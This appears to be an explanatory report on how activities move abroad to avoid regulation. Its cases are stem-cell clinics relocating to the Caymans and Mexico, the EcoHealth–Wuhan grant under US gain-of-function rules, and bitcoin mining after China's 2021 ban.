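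The company's treatment is now available in the Cayman Islands, about an hour's flight from Miami. Regenexx, the founders' brand, describes the Cayman clinic as the only place that offers the version with laboratory-grown cells. American doctors fly in to work there, while Regenexx clinics in the United States still offer procedures that don't require growing cells. Centeno writes in *Adding New Providers to Our Advanced Stem Cell Practice Site in Cayman* that the business wants American patients to be able to "follow the doctor they know and trust" to the island. But a disclaimer in Regenexx's *Blogging from the Caymans Again…* describes the Cayman clinic as independently owned and not affiliated with any American clinic in the network.

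This arrangement defeats the market-access hook because Bradford's condition that consumers stay put doesn't hold. Patients in pain will travel, and a flight from Miami adds little to the price of a treatment that costs thousands of dollars, so L, the lost home-market profit in the decision rule, is small. The FDA can prevent the clinic from growing and injecting cells in Colorado, but an American who buys the same service on Grand Cayman breaks no FDA rule.

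Celltex, a Houston company, divided its business in a similar way. It had been growing and reinjecting patients' cells for more than a year, and its customers included Texas governor Rick Perry. In September 2012 the FDA warned Celltex that its cells were unapproved drugs and that it hadn't fixed problems inspectors had found in its laboratory. The company soon stopped the injections. In January 2013 it told customers that it expected to offer the treatment through doctors in Mexico, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Stem Cell Company Moves Treatment out of U.S* (2013). But it kept the patients' cells in Houston and was building a new laboratory there. By the end of that year, some Americans had said on social media that they had received Celltex treatments in Cancún, according to *Saga of Texas Stem Cell Clinic Celltex Continues* (2013).

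US regulation almost certainly caused these moves. Celltex stopped injecting patients shortly after the FDA's letter, and Regenexx tells customers that the United States doesn't allow the treatment it offers on Grand Cayman.

### How the FDA fared in court

Regenerative Sciences lost its appeal in 2014. It had argued that its treatment was the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and that everything happened inside Colorado. The D.C. Circuit said the FDA was regulating the cell mixture, not the injection. It added that states could "gut" federal regulation of doctors if they could exempt a drug by calling its use medical practice. The mixture also contained doxycycline that had crossed state lines, and one such ingredient was enough to bring it under federal law. The court also rejected the claim that the cells were only minimally manipulated, because the company had admitted that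 growing them affected their characteristics.

That ruling left room for clinics that reinject cells on the same day without growing them. In May 2018 the FDA sued two such businesses, a clinic in Florida and a Californian company with a network of about 100 clinics (Mulero, 2018, *FDA Files Injunctions Against Stem Cell Clinics*). Their doctors removed fat from a patient, separated out a mixture of cells and injected it elsewhere in the body. BioNews reports that the Californian company charged $8,900 for one procedure and advertised it for conditions from Alzheimer's disease to erectile dysfunction.

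The FDA won the Florida case, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed that ruling in 2021. The agency lost the California case in 2022, when a district judge ruled that the cells were not drugs. For two years there was a real chance that clinics in the western United States could offer these treatments without moving abroad. The Ninth Circuit unanimously reversed the California ruling in 2024, holding that the mixture was a drug and that an exception for cells returned in the same surgery didn't cover it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. That isn't a ruling on the merits, as the Stanford law professor Hank Greely told BioNews, and the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

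The FDA has therefore kept its legal authority in the United States, but none of these rulings stops doctors licensed in the Cayman Islands from treating Americans there.

### Harm to patients

Unproven stem-cell treatments have led to hundreds of reports of harm, including blindness, paralysis and dangerous infections, according to ISSCR's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Lower Court, Reinforces FDA’s Authority*. ISSCR, the main international society of stem-cell scientists, campaigned for the FDA's position, but doctors have documented the most serious cases in detail.

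Patients have suffered harm after stem-cell injections both abroad and in the United States. Jim Gass, an American stroke patient, travelled to China, Argentina and Mexico for injections and later developed a large growth on his spine that contained another person's cells. In 2024 American health officials described three patients who had developed infections with a hard-to-treat bacterium after stem-cell injections in Mexico. In Florida, three women lost much or all of their sight after a clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes in 2015.

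Nobody knows how many people receive these treatments at home or abroad, so we can't tell whether going abroad is more dangerous. Going abroad does make follow-up harder, because the doctor who treats the infection is usually in a different country from the doctor who caused it.

### Did lawmakers loosen the rules because patients were leaving?

The clearest evidence linking a company's departure to a change in the law comes from Texas. In 2017 its legislature passed House Bill 810, which allows patients with severe chronic or terminal illnesses to receive experimental treatments with adult stem cells. A representative of Celltex testified for the bill, as did one from Patients For Stem Cells, a group that had publicised Celltex's treatments in Mexico (House Research Organization, *Allowing patients to access investigational stem cell treatments*, 2017). A press release from the bill's Senate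 sponsor, Paul Bettencourt, described the treatments as often a patient's last hope (*Texas Senate Unanimously Approves HB 810 to Bring Adult Stem Cell Therapies*, 2017).

But the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, C.S.H.B. 810* gives the bill's official purpose as sparing patients the slow process of getting an unapproved drug that is still in trials, and it doesn't mention travel abroad. Lawmakers who supported the bill mostly talked about a patient's right to choose, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Scientists Dismayed as Texas Leans into Unproved Stem Cell Treatments*. The treatments were also already popular in Texas before Celltex left. Cyranoski's *Stem-Cell Therapy Takes Off in Texas* describes doctors there injecting paying customers while the state put millions of dollars into the field. Celltex's experience with the FDA probably helped produce the law, but Texas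 might well have passed something similar if the company had closed instead of leaving.

The law also achieved less than its supporters hoped. Patients still had trouble getting treatment two years later, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1765* (2019). That bill would have stopped the government from blocking treatment unless the cells were "adulterated or misbranded". This exception is large, because adulteration and misbranding are the federal violations that Regenerative Sciences had committed. The legislature passed a House version of the bill that year, but a state can only decline to punish what federal law forbids, not authorise it.

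Montana and Florida have gone further. In 2023 Montana gave all patients access to experimental drugs that had passed an initial safety trial, and in 2025 it created a licence for clinics that offer them. Florida has allowed doctors since July 2025 to use some unapproved stem-cell treatments for orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain. Offshore clinics sell many of the same treatments, so lawmakers may have hoped to bring some of that business home. But Florida already had one of the country's largest concentrations of stem-cell clinics, and its law gave state approval to an existing trade.

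Japan's experience was almost the reverse. Before 2014, its clinics could sell cell treatments with very little oversight. A South Korean company, RNL Bio, sent Korean customers there because Korea treated laboratory-grown cells as drugs. One of these customers died in 2010 after an injection in Kyoto. RNL Bio also supplied the technology that Celltex used in Texas.

Japan's 2014 laws tightened the rules for clinics by making them submit their treatment plans to review committees. The laws also loosened the rules for companies, letting them sell a cell product for up to seven years on early evidence that it probably works. This loosening had more to do with building an industry around Japanese discoveries than with patients leaving, since patients were mainly travelling to Japan.

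South Korea is a more likely example of offshore treatment weakening the rules at home. A law that took effect in 2020 made it easier for hospitals to test unapproved cell treatments, and since February 2025 they have been able to charge some seriously ill patients for them. By then, Koreans had been going to Japan for such treatments for well over a decade. South Korea may have relaxed its rules because patients could easily avoid them, or because it wanted to match Japan's biotechnology industry. The sequence of events fits both explanations.

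The argument that regulation drives companies abroad had little success at the federal level in the United States. RAPS's *Former FDA Official Slams Regulation of Stem Cells* reports that Scott Gottlieb, the former official, and a co-author cited Regenerative Sciences' move to the Cayman Islands as a warning that FDA rules would drive companies away. Gottlieb became head of the FDA in 2017, and the agency sued the clinics in Florida and California in 2018.

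### The clinics that never left

The clinics that moved abroad are a small part of the industry. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, and Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell scientist, searched the internet in 2016 and found 351 American businesses selling unproven stem-cell treatments at 570 clinics. By 2021 Turner had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. Better searching may explain some of the nearly fivefold rise in clinics, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

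Most of these businesses had no need to leave, because the FDA rarely acted against them. When it clarified its rules in 2017, it gave most clinics three years to comply and then extended the deadline into 2021. The chance of punishment (p in the decision rule) was so low that staying and risking a warning letter made more sense than paying for a clinic on an island. Regenerative Sciences and Celltex left only after the FDA singled them out.

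The thousands of clinics in the United States explain the state laws better than the few abroad do, because they gave legislators many more constituents who had bought or sold a treatment or knew somebody who swore by it. The small number of offshore clinics is not good evidence that few domestic clinics would relocate if the FDA pursued them all, because weak enforcement now gives them little reason to leave.

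### Embryos made in New York and implanted in Mexico

Fertility treatment can also be divided between countries. In 2016 a boy was born after John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used mitochondrial replacement to help a mother who carried a fatal genetic disease in her mitochondria, the small structures that supply a cell with energy and have their own DNA. Zhang's team moved the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised the resulting egg.

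Since December 2015, Congress has prohibited the FDA from considering a trial in which doctors make inheritable genetic changes to an embryo. Zhang therefore could not legally carry out the whole treatment in the United States. His team made the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico, where doctors transferred it to the mother.

In August 2017 the FDA told Zhang in a letter that he could not lawfully make such embryos in the United States or export them, and objected that his company was still advertising the technique. The agency could do this because Zhang had done the laboratory work in New York. If he had done that work in Mexico too, the FDA would have had much less to object to.

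The birth did not loosen the American rule, which Congress has kept renewing in its annual spending bills. The same rule prohibits any trial meant to produce babies from gene-edited embryos, so a company that wanted to run one would have a strong reason to go abroad. After Zhang's case, it would also have reason to move its laboratory work there.

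## Was gain-of-function research moved abroad to escape American limits?

Gain-of-function research probably wasn't moved abroad to escape American limits, at least in the best-documented case. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and here the term means work that could make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some of it, and critics have since argued that this limit pushed risky work to a laboratory in Wuhan, China. But the American collaboration with that laboratory began before the limit, which applied to US public money wherever scientists spent it. A stronger criticism is that NIH knew far too little about the research it was paying for in Wuhan.

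### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some gain-of-function studies. Safety incidents at government laboratories had prompted the decision, according to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. Scientists could still test natural viruses unless they had reason to expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous.

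The pause was binding only on federal funding. Officials asked everyone else doing such work to stop voluntarily, but a laboratory with a private donor could legally continue in the United States. Federal rules controlled who could possess certain dangerous pathogens but otherwise generally did not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Like stem-cell scientists after 2001, scientists who wanted to avoid the pause therefore needed non-federal funding more than they needed to move abroad.

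In December 2017 HHS, NIH's parent department, replaced the pause with a system of case-by-case review:

1. NIH staff looked for proposals likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
2. They referred those proposals to a panel of experts at HHS.
3. The panel weighed the risks and benefits and could recommend extra safety measures.
4. NIH decided whether to fund the work and on what conditions.

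NIH told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when they were unsure whether a project needed further review. But the HHS panel saw only what NIH sent it, so it would never see a project that NIH had wrongly screened out.

### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied diseases passing from wildlife to people. In May 2014 NIH gave it a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect humans. EcoHealth used part of the money to pay the Wuhan Institute of Virology to do some of the work. This subaward came to $598,611 over five years, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023).

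| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | NIH awards the grant, and the Wuhan subaward starts in June |
| October 2014 | The funding pause begins |
| May 2016 | NIH warns EcoHealth that the pause may cover its work |
| July 2016 | NIH decides that it does not, but sets conditions |
| July 2018 | NIH decides that the 2017 framework does not cover the work either |
| September 2019 | EcoHealth's fifth-year progress report falls due |
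| April 2020 | NIH stops payments to the Wuhan institute and terminates the grant |
| July 2020 | NIH reinstates the grant but suspends all work under it |
| August 2021 | EcoHealth submits the progress report |
| November 2021 | NIH asks for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks |
| August 2022 | NIH ends the Wuhan subaward |
| January 2023 | The inspector general publishes the audit |
| September 2023 | HHS bars the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years |
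| January 2025 | HHS bars EcoHealth for five years |

NIH based its July 2016 decision largely on EcoHealth's own account. EcoHealth had said its planned hybrid coronaviruses were very unlikely to be dangerous, and it offered to stop if any grew unexpectedly well. NIH accepted this and made stopping a condition. The fifth-year award also required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain.

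When NIH read the fifth-year report in 2021, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had crossed that threshold. EcoHealth replied that NIH had misread the result, and that EcoHealth's fourth-year report, submitted on time in 2018, had already described the experiment. NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. The auditors did not judge the science, but they agreed with NIH that an annual report does not count as immediate notice.

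NIH shares much of the blame. It never defined "immediate", and the auditors found no sign that it followed up on the missing report until almost two years had passed. EcoHealth said that NIH's computer system had locked it out, but the auditors found no evidence of that. EcoHealth also failed to report its subawards in a public federal database for more than five years, which made it harder for outsiders to see where the money was going.

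### Did the pause push the work to Wuhan?

People who believe the research was moved abroad to escape American limits can point out that NIH suspected in 2016 that the work fell under the pause. The Wuhan institute continued it while the pause was in force, and NIH later concluded that one experiment had produced the kind of result it had worried about.

In 2018 EcoHealth also asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund related work with the Wuhan institute and the University of North Carolina. A draft of the proposal presented studying some of the viruses at a lower safety level as a way to save money. Ralph Baric, the North Carolina virologist on the project, commented that American laboratories used a higher level and that American researchers would probably "freak out". DARPA rejected the proposal. The draft is good evidence that looser safety practice could make work in China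 more attractive, but it provides little evidence about the pause, which had already ended.

The evidence that the work was not moved abroad to escape American limits is stronger. NIH awarded the grant almost five months before the pause began, and EcoHealth's scientists had been working with the Wuhan institute for about a decade by then. They also had a scientific reason to work in China, where SARS emerged in 2002 and bats carry many related viruses. The experts who reviewed the application for NIH valued the chance to study bat viruses near wildlife markets where people might catch them.

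NIH also let some comparable work continue in the United States. Baric's team was studying a hybrid bat coronavirus in North Carolina when the pause began, and NIH allowed the project to continue after reviewing it. This makes it hard to argue that the Wuhan experiments could have happened only abroad.

The pause applied to US-funded research wherever it took place, so moving a project from New York to Wuhan on the same NIH grant would not have exempted it. The move could have helped only if NIH failed to notice what was happening in Wuhan. NIH did struggle to find out, but nobody has produced good evidence that EcoHealth chose Wuhan for that reason. This looks much more like weak supervision of a foreign partner than an attempt to avoid regulation by moving abroad.

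The origin of COVID-19 is a separate question and remains unresolved. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either of the disputed experiments was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19. In 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, while the National Intelligence Council and four other American intelligence agencies leaned towards natural infection from an animal. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely, and the White House has since endorsed the laboratory-leak explanation. A World Health Organization advisory group said in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but that China had not shared the information needed to rule out a laboratory leak. Proof of a leak would not show that the American pause had sent the work to Wuhan.

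### How far a funding hook reaches

NIH can't regulate a Chinese laboratory, but it can attach conditions to grants it gives American organisations. EcoHealth had to include federal conditions in its contract with the Wuhan institute, with which NIH had no direct relationship, and check that the institute met them.

This worked well enough while everyone cooperated. EcoHealth's staff met Wuhan scientists at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and visited the city every year. After the pandemic began, the arrangement failed in three ways.

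- **The records were in China.** EcoHealth's contract gave it the right to examine the institute's records. But when NIH asked for the original notebooks and data files, the institute didn't provide them. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop paying the institute 18 months earlier. By then, neither of them had much left to withhold.
- **American inspectors had no right of entry.** In 2020 NIH demanded that an outside team inspect the institute before it would lift the suspension. A grant condition can make an inspection the price of more money, but it can't get an inspector through the door if the laboratory or its government refuses.
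- **Others could pay for the work.** NIH's conditions covered only what NIH funded. The Wuhan institute had Chinese government support, and the ten-year American funding ban doesn't stop it from doing the same research with that money.

By leaving the American system, the institute lost roughly $120,000 a year and its American partnerships. In the decision rule, that is a small R for a large national laboratory, especially if its government would rather keep the records private.

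The problem extended beyond Wuhan. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required Audit Reports for Foreign Grant Recipients* shows that NIH was missing about three quarters of the financial audits its foreign grantees owed. These audits wouldn't have revealed a dangerous experiment, but an agency that doesn't collect routine paperwork is unlikely to be good at spotting rarer problems.

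NIH has since tried to strengthen its oversight of foreign partners. In 2023 it announced that they would have to give the main grant recipient access to their notebooks and data at least once a year, so that NIH would not be asking for these records for the first time in a crisis. In May 2025 it stopped issuing awards with foreign subawards and announced a replacement in which each foreign partner would get its own award, linked to the main grant, and deal with NIH directly. This change is sensible, but it still doesn't give NIH the right to enter a partner's lab.

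### The Dutch export licence

The Netherlands used a different legal basis to control similar research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped pay for the work. An American advisory board asked for key details to be left out of Fouchier's paper and a related one from the University of Wisconsin, but it could only make recommendations. It withdrew most of its objections in March 2012.

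The Dutch government could go further, because European export controls cover technical information about some dangerous pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. The government said that sending the paper to an American journal was an export that needed a licence. Fouchier threatened to publish without one but eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. The Wisconsin team didn't need a licence, because American export rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish.

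Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. The rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court read that exemption narrowly and sided with the government. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding the main question, because Fouchier already had his licence.

The Dutch rule applied regardless of who had paid for the research, and breaking it was a crime, which made it a much stronger constraint on scientists than the threat of losing a grant. But it covered the export of knowledge, not the experiment, which Fouchier had already finished. It also applied only to information that started out in the Netherlands, so an export licence could slow the transfer of a Dutch technique to a foreign laboratory but would not affect a technique that the laboratory had developed itself.

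### Executive Order 14292 and its replacement policy

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace a Biden-era policy on risky pathogen research that was due to take effect the next day. Executive Order 14292 also required agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" (the White House named China and Iran as examples) and in any other country whose oversight fell short of American standards. In the United States, agencies had to suspend federally funded research of this kind until a new policy was ready.

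The Senate had already passed a ban on funding such work in China, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). NIH went further in June 2025 by including collaborations it did not fund, according to the University of Maine. By one count, in a report republished by the Chinese site Huxiu, the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The new policy was due in September 2025 but did not appear until July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the work as follows:

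| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere | Prohibited |
| Research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent review |
| Any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or person outside the United States | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after officials assess the threat and the institution's oversight |

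The ban on funding research in countries of concern covers all the life sciences, including work that has nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. It should prevent another grant like EcoHealth's, but it also means that NIH can't use grants to set safety conditions for laboratories in those countries, including China, or to request their notebooks.

Research without federal funds is still mostly outside the policy. The executive order called for a strategy to govern it, but according to the policy, stopping all such work by American organisations would require new legislation. Other options are left to a working group. But universities that take federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research paid for by others and report it once a year, so a university may have to disclose a privately funded experiment to keep its unrelated federal grants. Institutions with no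 federal funding are only strongly encouraged to follow the policy, and warned that ignoring it could hurt future funding applications.

The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a listed foreign entity. The restrictions apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent.

The policy is not yet fully in effect. Agencies were supposed to issue guidance and draw up the list of foreign entities by 17 November 2026, but neither seemed to be public in early December. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. Research suspended in 2025 stays suspended until agencies issue the guidance and the new review system is in place.

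### Could the bans themselves send work abroad?

Virologists have often warned that broad American bans could push research to countries with weaker supervision. The new policy gives them more reason to worry than the 2014 pause did, because it can apply to any biological agent, while the pause covered three kinds of virus. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). If researchers can't tell what is allowed, some will probably abandon even harmless projects, which foreign laboratories may then take up.

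The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. He also welcomes the policy as a step towards getting other countries to meet American standards. It could do that where foreign laboratories want American money and can qualify for it, but it gives laboratories in China no such incentive, because they can't qualify however safe they become.

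The warning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Few stem-cell scientists left the United States when federal funding tightened, and moving would be harder for a virologist who needs a high-containment laboratory than for most of those scientists. A wealthy donor or company could also pay for the work in the United States, so some of it may move to private American laboratories before it moves abroad. A new policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, meant to keep dangerous sequences from the wrong customers, also covers only federally funded science, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

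Foreign scientists could also do more of the work while Americans do less. In October 2026, NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban may prevent some dangerous infections during fieldwork. But many of the animals live in countries with their own virologists, who can keep collecting samples without American money and don't have to tell NIH what they find.

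## Where did bitcoin mining go after China banned it?

Much of China's bitcoin mining moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries with cheap electricity, but some continued in China in secret. Miners can relocate more easily than virologists because they can ship their equipment and restart it wherever there is power and an internet connection. China had the world's largest mining industry when it ordered the mines to close in June 2021, so the ban is a good test of how a territorial rule affects an activity that can easily move abroad.

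### Why mining moves easily

Mining is the process that adds transactions to bitcoin's public record. Computers around the world guess numbers until one finds a number that meets a condition in the bitcoin software, and its owner collects newly created bitcoins. Miners use standard machines that are useless for almost anything else. Electricity made up more than 80 percent of cash operating costs in a survey of 49 mining companies for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). Miners can sell bitcoins anywhere, and delivery costs almost nothing.

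Even before the ban, Chinese miners moved their machines every year. They used cheap hydropower in Sichuan during the rainy season and mostly coal power in Xinjiang during the dry season. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 percent during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1 to 9.6 percent. R, the cost of moving in the decision rule, is clearly low for an industry that already crosses China for cheaper power.

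### Where the machines went

The Cambridge researchers estimated each country's share of the world's hashrate, the computing power devoted to mining, from September 2019 to January 2022. The last column comes from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Share of hashrate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | Aug 2021 | Jan 2022 | Mid-2026 |
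|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | about 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |

The ban almost certainly caused the shutdown in China. Worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021, roughly China's share before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). By December the worldwide total had almost recovered.

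The rise in the American and Kazakh shares overstates the migration, because when one country's hashrate drops to zero, every other country's share rises even if no machines move. If China's 46 percent had vanished, the United States would have had 16.8 of the remaining 54 points, or 31 percent, and Kazakhstan would have had 15 percent. This effect accounts for about three quarters of each country's rise between April and August.

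Absolute figures are more informative. American hashrate rose from 26 exahashes per second (EH/s, or quintillions of guesses a second) in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of the added machines came from China, but others were new. One North American operator told The Information during the crackdown that it was adding 100,000 machines over a year that had begun before the ban. At the speed it quoted, those machines would add 10 EH/s. Bitcoin's price was also rising, and *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) found that imports of mining hardware surge around the world when crypto prices rise. Nobody knows how much of the American growth came from machines relocated from China.

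China's share of bitcoin mining had already fallen by almost 40 percent before the ban. Chinese miners may have been leaving early because the government had pressured the industry for years, or they may have kept running as many machines while the rest of the world added more. Part of the fall may also be an artifact of the sample, since the early data came from pools with Chinese roots and the American pool Foundry joined later.

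### How researchers locate a miner

Most miners join a pool, which combines their computing power, or hashrate, and shares out the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each mining facility that connects to it, which usually reveals the country. Three or four pools added up their hashrate by country and sent the totals to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which assumed that the rest of the world's hashrate was distributed the same way. The sample covered between 32 and 38 percent of global hashrate, according to the Centre's *Methodology*.

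A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a server in another country. In August 2021 the map attributed more than 9 percent of the world's mining to Ireland and Germany combined, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. The delay from a distant server normally gives miners a reason to avoid VPNs, since a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing. But Chinese miners in the summer of 2021 were likely to fear the police more than the delay.

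The map's figure of zero for China that July and August was therefore probably wrong. In September the estimate jumped to 30 EH/s, or 22 percent of the world total, and miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) concludes that many had probably kept mining through foreign servers and then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. Many Chinese machines did stop, though, at least for a while. Worldwide hashrate fell in June, and miners hiding their location could not have caused that drop, because researchers estimate the total from how quickly miners find new blocks, wherever they are.

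Komaromi and colleagues check the Cambridge estimates against Chinese customs records, which VPNs can't distort. All the major makers of mining machines are in mainland China, so the records show which countries bought the machines. Countries' shares of these imports correlate strongly with the Cambridge estimates. But the method misses second-hand machines, which matter a lot when an industry moves, and it can't measure mining inside China.

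### The return of covert mining

Mining in China has since grown again. At the end of October 2025 Hashrate Index put China's share of global bitcoin mining at 14 percent, while the data company CryptoQuant estimated 15 to 20 percent, according to a Reuters report in Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Canaan, the second-largest maker of mining machines, also earned more of its revenue in China, 30.3 percent in 2024 compared with 2.8 percent in 2022.

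Higher bitcoin prices encouraged the revival, as did surplus electricity and computing capacity in provinces where local governments had built too many data centres. Much of the mining seems to be in Xinjiang, a region of 1.6 million square kilometres with few people and plenty of energy. TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) bases this claim on sources in the mining-machine trade and acknowledges that firm proof is hard to find.

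In December 2025 officials inspected mines in Xinjiang, and estimates of the effect differ by a factor of five. The head of the chipmaker Nano Labs said that about 100 EH/s of hashrate had disappeared and at least 400,000 machines had shut down. Harper's *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (2025) reports that several industry sources confirmed a shutdown and that one put it at about 100 EH/s. But TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) found that American pools had lost even more hashrate at the same time, when a cold snap led to power cuts in parts of the country. Within days almost every large pool had recovered, and the lasting loss was around 20 EH/s.

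The lower figure is the better estimate of the lasting effect. An early edition of Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) reports China's hashrate falling from 145 to 125 EH/s over the quarter. The higher figure may be right for the first day or two, since some miners could have switched off while inspectors were nearby and restarted afterwards.

By mid-2026 China's computing power had fallen to 115 EH/s, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), but its share of the world total had edged up to 12.2 percent because low bitcoin prices had driven out miners elsewhere. China's legal industry had roughly 70 EH/s in early 2021. Newer machines need much less electricity per guess, so the comparison overstates the recovery. Even so, at the average efficiency that the Cambridge survey reported for mid-2024, 115 EH/s would take about 3.2 gigawatts, the output of three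 large nuclear reactors.

Despite its powers of surveillance, the Chinese government has therefore failed to stop an activity that uses gigawatts of electricity on its own territory, though it may not have tried very hard. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials tolerated mines in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as they kept a low profile, and that miners who boasted on social media drew inspections. A national ban also depends on local officials, who have little reason to search for the miners buying their surplus power. In such places, the chance of punishment, p in the decision rule, can be very low even if the penalty is severe.

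### Kazakhstan and other host countries

Kazakhstan's hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Repeated power cuts followed, and in January 2022 a week-long internet shutdown during political unrest forced miners to stop. The government raised taxes on mining and began to close unregistered mines. Since then it has rationed miners' electricity and made them sell some of their coins through its financial centre in Astana. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan was down to about 15 EH/s and had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries.

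The sudden arrival of large power users probably made the shortages worse, though nobody has separated their effect from the grid's other problems. Kazakhstan gained a mining industry partly because of China's ban and then decided it wanted less of it, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom, at least for a few years. The government has since signed a decree with tax exemptions for crypto businesses and provisions for gas-powered mining, so it may now want some of the industry back.

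Other host countries have set limits. Ethiopia froze new power permits for miners in mid-2025 because its grid was under strain, but its hashrate kept growing for months as mines already under construction opened. Norway turned against new mining facilities the same year. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose that quarter, probably because the state does most of the mining and enforces the ban against private miners on the residential grid.

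### Did the ban raise emissions?

The ban could have reduced China's emissions while increasing the world's, which would be a case of carbon leakage. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries et al., 2022) suggested that the ban had made bitcoin's environmental footprint worse.

Researchers generally estimate bitcoin's emissions by dividing the network's total electricity use between countries and multiplying each country's share by the emissions per kilowatt-hour generated there. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's model uses its mining map to divide the electricity use. The result depends heavily on where the machines went. In an invented example, a miner in China uses hydropower at 20 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for five months of the year and coal power at 1,000 grams for the other seven, which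 averages about 590 grams. Moving to a gas-heavy grid at 450 grams would cut the miner's emissions by about a quarter, while moving to a coal-heavy grid at 700 grams would raise them by almost a fifth.

Emissions per unit of electricity plausibly rose at first, because miners lost Sichuan's hydropower and many went to Kazakhstan, which burns a lot of coal. But any estimate that takes the August 2021 map at face value is seriously flawed because it includes no mining in China in the middle of Sichuan's rainy season. National averages can also mislead if miners buy power directly from a dam or a gas well.

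Any increase may not have lasted. The Cambridge survey estimated 39.8 million tonnes of emissions from 138 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour, with only 8.9 percent of the power coming from coal. But its sample is skewed toward cleaner mines. Three quarters of the hashrate it covered was in the United States, Russia was underrepresented, and covert mines in Xinjiang are unlikely to have reported their energy sources.

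### Did China achieve its aims?

Chinese officials said the ban would protect financial stability and save energy, and they also linked it to China's climate targets. It was most successful at financial control. Komaromi and colleagues argue that mining can undermine capital controls because it lets people pay for electricity in yuan and get an asset they can sell abroad for dollars, without using a bank. The ban stopped people from doing this openly and on a large scale. With 12.2 percent of the world's hashrate, covert miners in China would still earn about 20,000 new bitcoins a year, worth roughly $1.2 billion at mid-2026 prices. That is a small amount for an economy of China's size, but the remaining miners are the hardest to monitor, and Chinese residents can also try to reach offshore crypto exchanges.

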